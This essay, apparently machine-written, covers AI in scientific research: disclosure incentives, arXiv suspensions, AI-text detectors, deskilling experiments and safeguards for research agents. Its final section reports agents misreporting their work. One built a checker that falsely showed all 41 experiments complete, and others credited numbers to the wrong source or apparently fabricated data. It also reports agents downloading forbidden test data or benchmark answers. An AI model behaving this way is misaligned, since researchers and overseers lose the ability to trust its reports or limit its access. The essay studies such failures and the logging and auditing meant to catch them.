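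Most of that work was very different from a scientific paper, but Castellacci and colleagues cite a similar result for manuscripts. When readers learned that AI had helped, their ratings of a manuscript's quality fell by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. That could change the decision on a borderline paper.

Authors who care only about their reputation would weigh the certain loss of trust from disclosing AI use against the risk of exposure. If exposure reduces trust three times as much as disclosure does, disclosing is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above one in three. That chance is probably far lower for an author who uses AI to polish an introduction.

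This can lead to adverse selection. In the classic example, buyers of used cars cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer an average price, and the owners of good cars stop selling. Suppose a journal receives 60 papers written with AI, 30 from careful authors and 30 from careless ones, and only 20 authors, all of them careful, disclose it. If the editor gives extra scrutiny to papers with a disclosure, none of it reaches the careless authors. Some of the 20 will probably not disclose their use of AI next time.

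Castellacci and colleagues blame this incentive for the low rates of disclosure. The eating disorder survey offers only limited support for this, because 16% of the non-disclosers mentioned how others would see them, while 60% said their use was too minor to disclose. People may be reluctant to admit that they hid something to protect their reputation. But if their answers are roughly accurate, journals would get more disclosures by spelling out which uses count than by making disclosure less damaging to researchers' reputations.

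### Suspensions and retractions

404 Media reported that Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced the suspensions on X. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that it suspends an author only on "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Such evidence would include a reference to a nonexistent paper or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. A detection program flags suspect submissions, and readers can report papers it missed.

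After the year is over, authors can ask arXiv to reinstate them. Depending on the offence, they may then have to submit peer-reviewed work, usually three times, before the restriction ends. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, which gives each of them a reason to read the reference list. It makes exceptions for people listed as authors without their consent, and for collaborations with thousands of members, which it expects to find and punish the person responsible.

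The risk of suspension can make checking worthwhile for an author who would otherwise skip it. In the data-cleaning script example, the 40-minute check was worth the researcher's own time only if she expected each missed error to waste at least 115 minutes of it. Suppose the errors are fabricated references instead, and a year's suspension is as bad for her as losing 200 hours of work. Then a chance of about 1% that arXiv catches each missed one is enough to make the check worthwhile.

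The true chance is probably higher, since Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv's moderators stopped about a fifth of non-existent references even before the new penalty. Authors can also avoid most of the risk by using academic search tools such as Consensus and Elicit, which almost never invented papers when the librarian Tay tested 100 references.

But the penalty covers only errors that leave proof in the paper. If a script puts brain scans in the wrong order, or a model misreads a real source, arXiv has nothing in the paper to find. The penalty therefore gives authors a strong new reason to check their reference lists but almost none to check their analyses. A dishonest author could avoid it by running a citation checker on an otherwise worthless paper. *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity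 experts welcomed the suspensions but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale. The large audits of fabricated references end before May 2026, so they can't show whether the threat of suspension has deterred anyone.

Journals can retract a paper, as *PNAS* did with the commentary on the ageing brain. This punishes the authors, but other researchers may have relied on the paper by then. Screening references at submission avoids that problem, though somebody has to check every reference it flags. Current checkers raise so many false alarms that an editor could spend an hour on a paper that has no problems. The journal could instead send the flagged references back to the author to check, who saved time by using AI and probably has the cited papers at hand.

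### Detecting AI-written text

Editors could also use software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, but they would risk accusing people wrongly. In the example of the word "intricate", AI wrote a fifth of all abstracts and 73% of those that contain the word. An editor who accused everyone who used it would be wrong 27% of the time, even though the word gives a good estimate for abstracts as a group. Real detectors use much more than one word and do better, but He and Bu warn that their own methods can mistake formulaic technical prose, or the style of non-native English speakers, for AI text.

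Many detectors flag predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar constructions. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on human-written essays from an English test for foreign students, and on average the detectors classed 61% of them as AI-generated. Detectors have changed since then, so that figure is a poor guide to how often today's products are wrong. Before using a detector, a journal should test it on papers from before ChatGPT, including many by authors who are not native speakers, because any of those papers it flags is a false alarm.

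Even a perfect detector of AI text would often be a poor guide to whether a paper is sound. It would flag a careful paper that AI had only translated, and miss a faulty AI-written analysis that the author describes in their own words. Most journals allow AI polishing and some forbid wholesale generation, but He and Bu could not distinguish the two. arXiv's suspensions avoid some of this unfairness because they depend on proof that nobody checked the text, not on its style.

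Detectors are more useful for evaluating rules than for judging authors. In autumn 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review, because so many seemed to be AI-written. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) tested this reasoning with two detection methods. AI text was more common in review papers, but there are so many more papers of other kinds that the rule reaches only about one AI-written paper in seven. It could also halve the number of papers in computers and society, where reviews are common.

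### Who does the extra work?

Volunteers do much of the work of filtering submissions to arXiv. The server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) adds that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. If each ticket took ten minutes, that month's tickets would take 1,500 hours, the work of about nine full-time employees.

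Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. This also delays good papers, which can wait for days or weeks. Better software would help, but Sigurðsson says the hard part is testing and deploying tools, because they soon become outdated as AI improves and authors adapt.

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. A cap doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI wrote a paper, so it cannot lead to false accusations of AI use. It also gives prolific authors a reason to send their best work and to combine several thin papers into one.

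The cap did not reduce total submissions in its first month. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Adjusted for October's extra day, submissions rose only about 1% from September, compared with an average of almost 3% a month over the previous two years. The slower growth might be an early effect of the cap or ordinary variation. Most authors never submit three papers in a month, and a large research group can presumably spread its papers among its members.

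Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science on arXiv to the hours volunteers can spare. A team that uses AI and automated laboratory equipment might produce more than two sound papers a month, but the cap restricts it as much as someone who submits junk. Rejected papers also count toward the limit. The limit on applications to the National Institutes of Health has the same weakness. How much good work these caps hold back depends on how many prolific authors are careful, and arXiv's submission totals and ticket numbers don't measure that.

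### Matching rules to different failures

Castellacci and colleagues argue that no single rule can work, because AI causes several problems for research as a whole. Their proposal, Responsible Research with AI, grew out of a debate among researchers, mostly economists, in April 2026. The motion was that the benefits of AI in research outweigh its risks and that academic self-regulation is enough to manage those risks. The vote was 10–6 in favour before the debate and 9–8 in favour after it. Those who changed their minds still accepted the benefits but no longer believed that self-regulation was enough.

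The proposal has four principles, each with its own measures.

| Problem | Principle | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Editors and hiring committees cannot tell what the researcher did and what AI did | Disclosure | Authors state which tasks AI helped with, in more detail for riskier tasks |
| Students hand over the work that would have taught them a skill | Differentiation | Doctoral programmes decide what students may delegate at each stage |
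| Governments see more papers per researcher and cut budgets | Narrative | Funders state in advance what they will not conclude from a rise in publications |
| Rules cost the most where resources are scarcest | Proportionality | Publishers supply ready-made forms, and funders pay for help with compliance |

Under the proposal, how much detail authors must disclose depends on the chance that an error goes unnoticed, multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose an author misses 5% of the mistakes that AI makes when it edits her prose, and each missed mistake wastes ten minutes of readers' time. The expected loss is half a minute per mistake. If she misses half of the mistakes that AI makes in an analysis script, and each missed mistake wastes 50 hours of other researchers' time, the expected loss is 25 hours per mistake. Language editing therefore needs only a short declaration, while code and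 statistical analysis need records that somebody else can check.

This would preserve most of the time saved on editing, which matters especially to people who write in a second language. Keeping records of an analysis takes longer, but a researcher who wants to repeat the work needs many of them anyway. Castellacci and colleagues want publishers to measure how long authors spend on disclosure, but they give no estimate.

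The proposal is weakest on the narrowing of research topics. Castellacci and colleagues treat this as one of the three main ways AI can benefit individual researchers at the expense of science, but none of their four principles addresses it directly. Under the closest measure, funders and universities would give more weight to things that AI does not inflate, such as replications and shared data. That might reduce the reward for publishing many similar papers, but it would give researchers no particular reason to study questions with little data.

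Under the narrative principle, research organisations should also tell funders that AI redistributes work without reducing the total. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, scientists put most of the time they saved back into research, which fits this claim. But the claim rests partly on a theoretical model, and the organisations that would repeat it have an interest in protecting their budgets. Castellacci and colleagues acknowledge that people could dismiss the principle as advocacy.

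They also say what would prove them wrong. Journals will probably adopt detailed disclosure at different times, so editors could compare how reviewers treat papers with and without it. If reviewers still marked down papers with detailed statements after journals had required and displayed such statements for some time, disclosure could not become a sign of careful work, and the proposal would have to rely on audits instead. If mandatory disclosure produced no more compliance than voluntary disclosure, it would need enforcement. The comparison would be imperfect because the first journals to change their rules will differ from the rest.

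Supporters of disclosure rules hope that disclosure will follow the example of clinical trial registration, in which researchers publish their plans before they collect data. Many researchers at first saw registration as a sign of distrust, but over about a decade it became a mark of quality, largely because leading journals required it. Disclosure is harder to check, however, because anyone can compare a registered plan with the finished paper, but readers of a paper with no AI statement have nothing to compare it with to tell whether AI was used.

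Castellacci and colleagues also predict that, under voluntary rules, authors will disclose low-risk uses most often, because admitting to an AI-generated analysis is more embarrassing than admitting to AI editing. The eating disorder researchers' answers suggest the opposite, since they mostly left out uses they considered minor. If that is typical, a rule requiring a statement for every edit would produce many statements of little value, and journals might do better to ask only about analysis, code and literature searches.

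General principles have a poor record of changing what researchers do. Lin (2024), in *Beyond principlism*, counts more than a hundred sets of AI ethics principles and policies from 2015 to 2022 and criticises them as too numerous, too abstract and too focused on risks. Principles such as transparency and privacy can also conflict. For example, a researcher who publishes every prompt to be transparent may reveal what her interviewees told her in confidence.

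*Responsible Research with AI* partly answers this objection, which Lin made two years earlier. It names who should act at each stage of research and what they could measure, so a journal or funder could use it as a starting point. It offers less help to a doctoral student deciding whether to disclose that a model suggested her statistical test.

Lin's advice is closer to what the student needs. He recommends documenting any use beyond basic editing, including the tool and version, what it contributed, the prompts and data, the settings, and how much its answers varied. By this rule, the student should mention the model's suggestion. But a project with a coding agent can involve thousands of prompts, and Lin lets researchers decide how much of that record is practical to keep. He also tells researchers to compare AI with the best alternative, including not using it, which might have prevented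 the *PNAS* retraction.

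## Can training and working habits prevent over-reliance?

Suspensions, retractions and disclosure rules concern what is in a paper, so they don't help when a paper is correct but its author can't explain it. For example, a doctoral student may not know why her coding agent dropped a fifth of the observations. If the agent makes a mistake in her next study, she probably won't notice.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish single failures of judgement, such as accepting a wrong answer, from a lasting habit of letting AI do one's thinking. Both can lead to deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that deskilling is a greater concern with language models than with calculators, which made people worse at mental arithmetic but did little harm. A calculator is highly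 reliable and replaces one narrow skill, whereas language models still make mistakes and can replace the reading and reasoning that people need to notice those mistakes.

This reply becomes somewhat weaker as models become more reliable. But *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that understanding matters even when the result is certain. A mathematician who accepts a computer-checked proof without following it knows that the theorem is true, much as she might if a trustworthy colleague had told her, but she doesn't know why it is true.

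### Illusions of understanding

The best-known version of this worry comes from Messeri and Crockett (2024), who warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that scientists might "produce more but understand less". They argued that scientists have to rely on what others know, which usually works well, but that people tend to confuse knowledge they can look up with knowledge they have. In earlier experiments, people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after learning that scientists understood it, and people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew. Messeri and Crockett expected AI to have a similar effect, especially because many scientists see it as more objective than people.

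A biologist whose model predicts with 97% accuracy which cells will become cancerous may feel she understands why, although the model may have picked up a pattern that has nothing to do with the cause. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth. They also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit AI tools. In a third illusion, of objectivity, scientists overlook the viewpoints built into a tool. Hao and colleagues measured a narrowing of topics that is consistent with the illusion of breadth, but they did not test whether scientists were aware of the narrowing.

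Messeri and Crockett did not test their argument in an experiment on scientists, and they listed whether expertise protects people as an open question. A small later study supports part of their argument. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This task differs from explaining a scientific result, though.

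### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, most of them freelance or professional developers. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

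The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill people most need for checking AI-written code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

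People can also fail to understand their own code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group built a more accurate game in less time but scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked. When everyone had to add features without the agent, the agent group did little better than the other group, although it had started from better code.

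With the agent, beginners submitted code as accurate as that of experienced students but understood less of it, so a supervisor who sees only the code can't tell which students understand it. In both groups, students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood their code better. This suggests that expertise protects people to some extent, at least with code.

An experiment that included researchers found a smaller loss. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professional developers program both with and without AI. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) reports that participants completed more than twice as much of the task with AI, but their median score on technical questions about the code fell from 100% to 87.5%. Many researchers would probably accept that trade for a script they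 will use once, but not for one that produces their main result.

Evidence on critical thinking in general is weaker. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys in which frequent AI users tended to score worse on critical thinking, and knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used AI. These surveys can't show that AI was the cause, because people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more.

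Few participants in these experiments were researchers. Balepur and colleagues recruited 11 doctoral students among their original 59 participants, and most of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had a bachelor's degree. But learning an unfamiliar library is much like a doctoral student's first use of a statistics package, so the results probably carry over to that kind of work. They are less informative about a professor who delegates something she has done for twenty years. The experiments lasted an hour or two, so they can't show whether people catch up later or fall further behind.

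The experiments also count against a strong version of Messeri and Crockett's argument. Shen and Tamkin's AI group reported learning less than the other group did, and Balepur and colleagues' agent users said they understood their code less well, so people apparently noticed the loss to some extent. But the students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, so making people aware of the problem may not be enough to change how they work.

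### Which ways of using AI preserve learning?

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members into six patterns.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
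| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and finished slightly sooner. Those who had AI write the code and then asked about it scored more than twice as high as those who delegated everything, and took only four and a half minutes longer. But only two people did this, and all participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked questions may have been more curious people who would have learned more anyway.

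*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger sample. In one of its three experiments, 585 people recruited online solved fraction problems, about half of them with AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of these and the control group 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on a short test beforehand, which makes it less likely that ability explains the difference. But participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so some may have stopped trying once the AI was gone.

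A few trials have randomly assigned the kind of AI help people get. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews one by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. When the chatbot gave hints instead of solutions, practice scores rose by 127% and the team found no significant loss on the exam. This is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters, because the students did not choose which kind they got.

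AI doesn't always reduce learning. Fan also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes of 211 students, some of whom had access to an AI assistant. On a later supervised test, taken without the assistant, those students did better than the others, and they kept most of the gain a week later. The gains were mostly among students who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Fan concludes that these trials are too small and too tied to particular settings to show whether AI is weakening skills across society.

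### Does training help?

If the way people use AI matters, teaching them to use it better should help. In *Impact of an AI workshop on knowledge and attitudes toward AI*, Verdaguer-Tremolosa, Kotoreni and colleagues (2026) surveyed surgeons before and after a 90-minute session on using AI in scientific publishing, held at a surgical congress in June 2026. The session covered fabricated references, confidentiality and disclosure. Thirty-nine people answered the first survey and 41 the second, and the team could match the responses of 34 people across the two. Of these, 18 rated their knowledge higher afterwards, 13 the same and three lower. In the second survey, 40 of the 41 said they would always or almost always verify references from AI.

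The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change in people's answers came from the teaching itself. People who have just attended a session on checking references know which answer the organisers hope for. Before the workshop, 30 of the 39 had already said that they rarely or never trusted AI content without verification. The second survey asked about intentions, and nobody later counted how many references the surgeons checked or how many errors they caught. The workshop might do more for people like the 40% of Sajjad and colleagues' respondents who had never heard that AI fabricates references.

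A randomised trial could answer these questions cheaply. The organisers could offer the workshop to a random half of the applicants now and to the rest three months later. Before the second session, they could give everyone a manuscript with ten planted errors and compare how many each half finds. Fan's review, which is not systematic, includes no trial of this kind. In the Pakistani trial of flawed AI advice, twenty hours of training clearly did not fully protect the doctors from being misled, though they might have done even worse without it.

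Longer courses can address understanding as well as errors. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a course at Lehigh University that teaches students to review literature with AI. Students must be able to explain and defend every claim they submit, however much AI contributed. This rule addresses the problem of the student who has a correct analysis that she can't explain. By the end, students reported much more confidence in spotting fabrications, but this study had no control group either, and confidence is a poor guide to how well people check.

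The course meets for two hours and 40 minutes a week over 13 weeks, or about 35 hours. Codreanu and colleagues' respondents reported that AI saved them seven hours a week, so the course takes roughly as much time as AI saves in five weeks. It would be well worth the time if it permanently improved how a student works, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### What better habits cost

Gogovi also teaches students to match their checking to each tool's known weaknesses. They check every reference that a chatbot produces from memory, but only a quarter of the details that a tool such as Elicit extracts from papers it has retrieved. If a student has a table of 40 sample sizes and each takes three minutes to check, checking a quarter of them takes half an hour instead of two hours.

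However, a sample can miss isolated errors. If two of the 40 sample sizes are wrong, a random ten will include neither of them 56% of the time. If six are wrong, the student has an 85% chance of finding at least one, and then she knows to check the rest. Spot checks can therefore reveal that a tool is unreliable, but they are a poor way to remove the last few errors. The rules also need regular updating. Gogovi assumes that chatbots fabricate 30% to 50% of bibliographic details, but newer tools that search before they answer rarely invent papers. They more often cite real papers for claims those papers don't support.

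Another habit is to attempt the task before asking AI. The researcher gets practice she would otherwise miss, but a serious attempt can take up all the time AI saves. In the example of the cleaning script, using AI with a 40-minute check saved 24 minutes. If the researcher first spends half an hour trying to write the script, she loses six minutes overall. If she instead spends ten minutes writing down the steps she expects and how many patients should remain at the end, she still saves 14 minutes and has something to compare the script with. It is unknown whether ten minutes of planning preserves much skill.

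Researchers can also write a draft themselves and ask AI to criticise it. In a trial of 968 adults that Fan reviews, participants practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided their attempts, and their skills improved considerably. However, the criticism has to be specific. In another trial, students had about three times the odds of revising their work when AI feedback specified what to change than when it only prompted them to reflect. Researchers who use AI only for criticism lose most of the time it could save on drafting, so this approach makes most sense for work they want to get better at.

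Asking for an explanation after the AI has done the work adds the least time, only a few minutes per task in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. But Kim and colleagues found that explanations also make people more likely to accept wrong answers, so a researcher who uses them to learn still needs another way to check the result.

### Should people delegate only what they can already do?

Messeri and Crockett consider the risk low when a scientist uses AI for something within her expertise, such as code she could have written herself with enough time. Some of the software engineering researchers proposed restricting AI to such tasks. An expert who follows this rule keeps most of the time savings and can check the output. But doctoral students can't yet do many of the tasks their research requires, and they learn those tasks by doing them.

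Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, point out that a doctoral student's tasks both produce results and teach her how to do research. AI can help with the results while removing the practice. Angelini and Lyrvall analysed a 2025 *Nature* survey of 3,785 doctoral students in science and medicine, who had chosen to take part. About 53% used AI for their research at least weekly. Roughly half were comfortable using it to summarise literature, but only about 30% were comfortable using it to collect and analyse data.

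Many students therefore seem to draw a line between supporting work and the core of their research. But summarising papers also teaches a student to judge evidence, so beginners may be drawing that line in the wrong place. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* proposes asking, for each research method, where understanding comes from. In a systematic review of a well-organised literature, it comes mainly from combining the findings, so AI can do the searching and screening. In ethnography, it comes from the researcher's relationship with the people she studies, so replacing her with AI would change the research itself.

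A student who does more by hand will fall behind classmates who delegate. In the script example, a script takes 120 minutes by hand and 66 with AI, including checks and repairs. If a student needs 50 scripts for her doctorate, she will spend 100 hours writing them all herself, while a classmate who uses AI throughout will spend 55. If she writes the first ten herself and delegates the rest, she will spend 64 hours, only nine more than her classmate. A real student would take longer over her first scripts, and nobody knows whether ten are enough, but students can learn a skill before delegating it without necessarily losing most of the time saved.

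Supervisors can help by choosing practice tasks with known answers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that students run experiments and reproduce established results themselves, even when a model could predict the outcome. A student who reanalyses a published dataset can compare her result with the original, so she learns to recognise her own mistakes without putting a new finding at risk. Such practice takes time away from new research, so a student who volunteers for it may have fewer papers when she applies for jobs.

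Doctoral programmes could require such practice instead of leaving the decision to each student. If everyone in a department has to analyse their first dataset without AI, nobody there gains an advantage by skipping it. Students at other universities could still gain one, unless hiring committees also look for evidence of skill. A committee could ask each shortlisted candidate to explain an analysis from one of their papers. This test might take twenty minutes and would be hard to pass without understanding the work.

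## Do the safeguards hold when AI agents carry out the research?

A researcher who chose her own methods can usually explain an analysis in twenty minutes. Explaining it is much harder if an AI agent planned and ran the analysis and drafted the paper while she did something else. Most researchers don't work this way yet. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists in early 2026, 81% had tried chatbots for research but only 20% had adopted coding agents, according to Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026).

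A researcher using a chatbot can check each answer before asking for the next, but an agent may take hundreds of steps before she sees anything. Mo (2026) points out in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that agents can run for days or weeks, which can be too long for a scientist to review.

An early error can also invalidate all the work that follows. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and nothing corrects the mistakes, a 50-step run has only about a 60% chance of being error-free. Agents do correct many of their own mistakes, but their checks can share a flaw with the work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but whose script scheduled them at only one. The agent then built a checker that compared the finished experiments with the script's list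 instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 experiments complete although four were missing, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

Agents can also act on files, websites and laboratory equipment, so a mistake may do harm before anyone reads the results. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) told an agent not to download the test data for a protein-prediction task, but it downloaded the data anyway. A model that has seen the test data can score well without being good at prediction.

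### How reliable are papers written by agents?

Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas for following up fifteen of their papers. Nine AI agents then each worked alone on every idea, from the experiments to the finished paper. An AI judge graded the results against conditions the scientists had reviewed. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the part on integrity, which covers, for example, whether the numbers in the paper match the agent's records.

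| Model | Papers that passed on integrity (of 15) | Individual integrity conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Six other models | 0 each | 54.4% to 66.5% |

A paper failed if it broke a single condition, so some papers failed over small errors. One agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 rounds when its logs showed 320. Newer models also did much better. Claude Opus 5 passed on none of its papers, while Opus 5.5 passed on four. But these agents had no human supervision, and the results suggest that a researcher who submitted their papers without reading them would often publish false statements.

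Most of the wrong numbers were real numbers taken from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 211 numerical results from these papers to the agents' files and found 53 without proper support. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace, so this is not an overall error rate. Forty-seven of the 53 came from the wrong place, such as a standard deviation given instead of an average, or an older method's score credited to the new one. The other six did not appear in the files as results. Searching the files for each number would miss most of these errors, because the number is there.

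Undark (2026) describes a test in which two earlier agents sometimes appeared to make up datasets and analyse them while reporting that they had used the original one.

Peer reviewers who see only the manuscript are unlikely to notice either problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automated reviewer read agents' manuscripts and rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading AI conference. Reviews that also covered the code and logs showed the rating was too high.

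### What scientists want from agents

Ai2, a research institute that builds AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), Ai2 found the participants through its earlier surveys and describes the study as exploratory.

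Several participants already compared AI answers with the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes, and about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. With an agent, they might also need to know which sources it left out, whether it followed the requested method and what information it accessed. They could not learn this from a correct answer alone, because an agent can get a good result while reading files it had no permission to use.

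Participants wanted stronger protection for data about the people they study. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about giving a model someone else's unpublished work. One political scientist, however, feared that limits on what AI may discuss could obstruct research on political violence and human rights abuses.

The scientists disagreed about which decisions to keep for people. One biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. An early-career biologist deliberately limited AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach later. A procedure worth automating for an experienced scientist might still be worth doing by hand for a trainee.

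Ai2 proposes testing whether agents overlook contrary evidence or open files without permission, but it has not yet developed these tests. It also wants records of agents' actions and detailed controls over data access. Other teams have begun trying similar safeguards.

### Logs and reruns

Suppose an agent reports that patients who took a drug slept 40 minutes longer. A good log links that number to the code that calculated it, the exact version of the data, and the earlier step that excluded some of the patients, so a researcher can trace the claim back without reading the whole record. In Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers, each figure comes with its code, the software environment and the messages that led to it, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic, NVIDIA Move AI Agents Deeper into Scientific Workflows* (2026). But of the 24 research systems covered in *Autonomous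 Research Agents*, 83% released their code and only 38% released the records or random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to repeat a run.

To test how much logs help, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the reports of each of three AI research systems, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and had AI auditors search for the altered ones. On a scale where 1 means finding every altered claim with no false alarms, the best auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's logs and 0.268 without them. Auditors did worse with the other systems' records, which were less organised. In one case, the researchers deleted a warning that an agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

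The logs helped people too. Eight reviewers had an hour each to find planted errors in an agent-written paper. The four who had only the paper and its code found one planted error between them, while the four who also had the logs and an AI auditor found an average of 3.5 each. This safeguard therefore helped reviewers catch more errors in the same amount of time. However, Queen and colleagues were testing their own system on very few people, and 19 of the 33 problems that the second group reported did not match a planted error. Some of the 19 may have been real mistakes in the paper and others false alarms.

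Another proposal is to rerun the analysis from scratch, which can reveal results that the code never produced but also repeats any mistakes in the code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes eight agent projects in which a second run gave the same numbers even though the code did not do what the project's paper claimed. An automated check that read the code caught seven of them. A second analyst, human or AI, could instead write new code, given only the question and the raw data. The new code is less likely to contain the same mistake, but writing it could double the work.

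### Permissions and approval

DiscoveryAgent's forbidden download shows that an instruction is a weak safeguard by itself. Queen and colleagues used the logs to find the round in which it happened. They then restored an earlier saved version of the project, blocked the relevant web addresses, restricted the agent's access to system files and reran the later rounds. They also excluded another system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet.

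A researcher can limit an agent's permissions before the work starts. She might give it a read-only copy of her data and one folder for its output, but no account that can send email or order chemicals. This takes a few minutes and adds no checking afterwards. The limits can remove some benefits, since an agent without internet access can't search the literature. They also don't prevent or catch errors in the work the agent is allowed to do.

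People can also approve an agent's plans before it acts. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of AI support for scientists working with complex data, participants were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. But approving every action would use up much of the time the agent saves. At a minute each, 200 approvals take more than three hours, and people would probably start approving actions without reading them.

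DiscoveryAgent asks for approval only between rounds of research, when the scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis. One astronomer used it to develop a model that estimates the distances to galaxies. The agent trained 190 versions of the model, but the astronomer steered the project through only 16 rounds. In the protein task, a version of the agent guided by a machine learning scientist made slightly better predictions than one that chose its own hypotheses (a typical correlation with real measurements of 0.551, against 0.531). This comparison covered only one scientist and one task.

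It makes sense to require approval of the hypothesis, because an expert can reject a poor one before the agent works on it for days. When Ai2 worked with medical researchers at Providence, its agent proposed hypotheses that looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without expert knowledge. Agents may also be slow to give up a bad idea. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the materials scientist Anoop Krishnan describes AI that keeps its hypothesis or plan despite clear evidence against it.

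Approval points are also a convenient time to record who decided what. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) proposes that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI shaped.

### Checking a random sample of steps

A researcher who can't read every step can check a random sample. If 5% of the steps in a long run are wrong, the chance that 20 random steps include at least one error is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The table shows how that chance changes with the sample size, assuming each step takes five minutes to check.

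| Steps checked | Checking time | Chance of finding an error if 5% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | About 5 hours | 95% | 45% |
| 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 99% | 63% |

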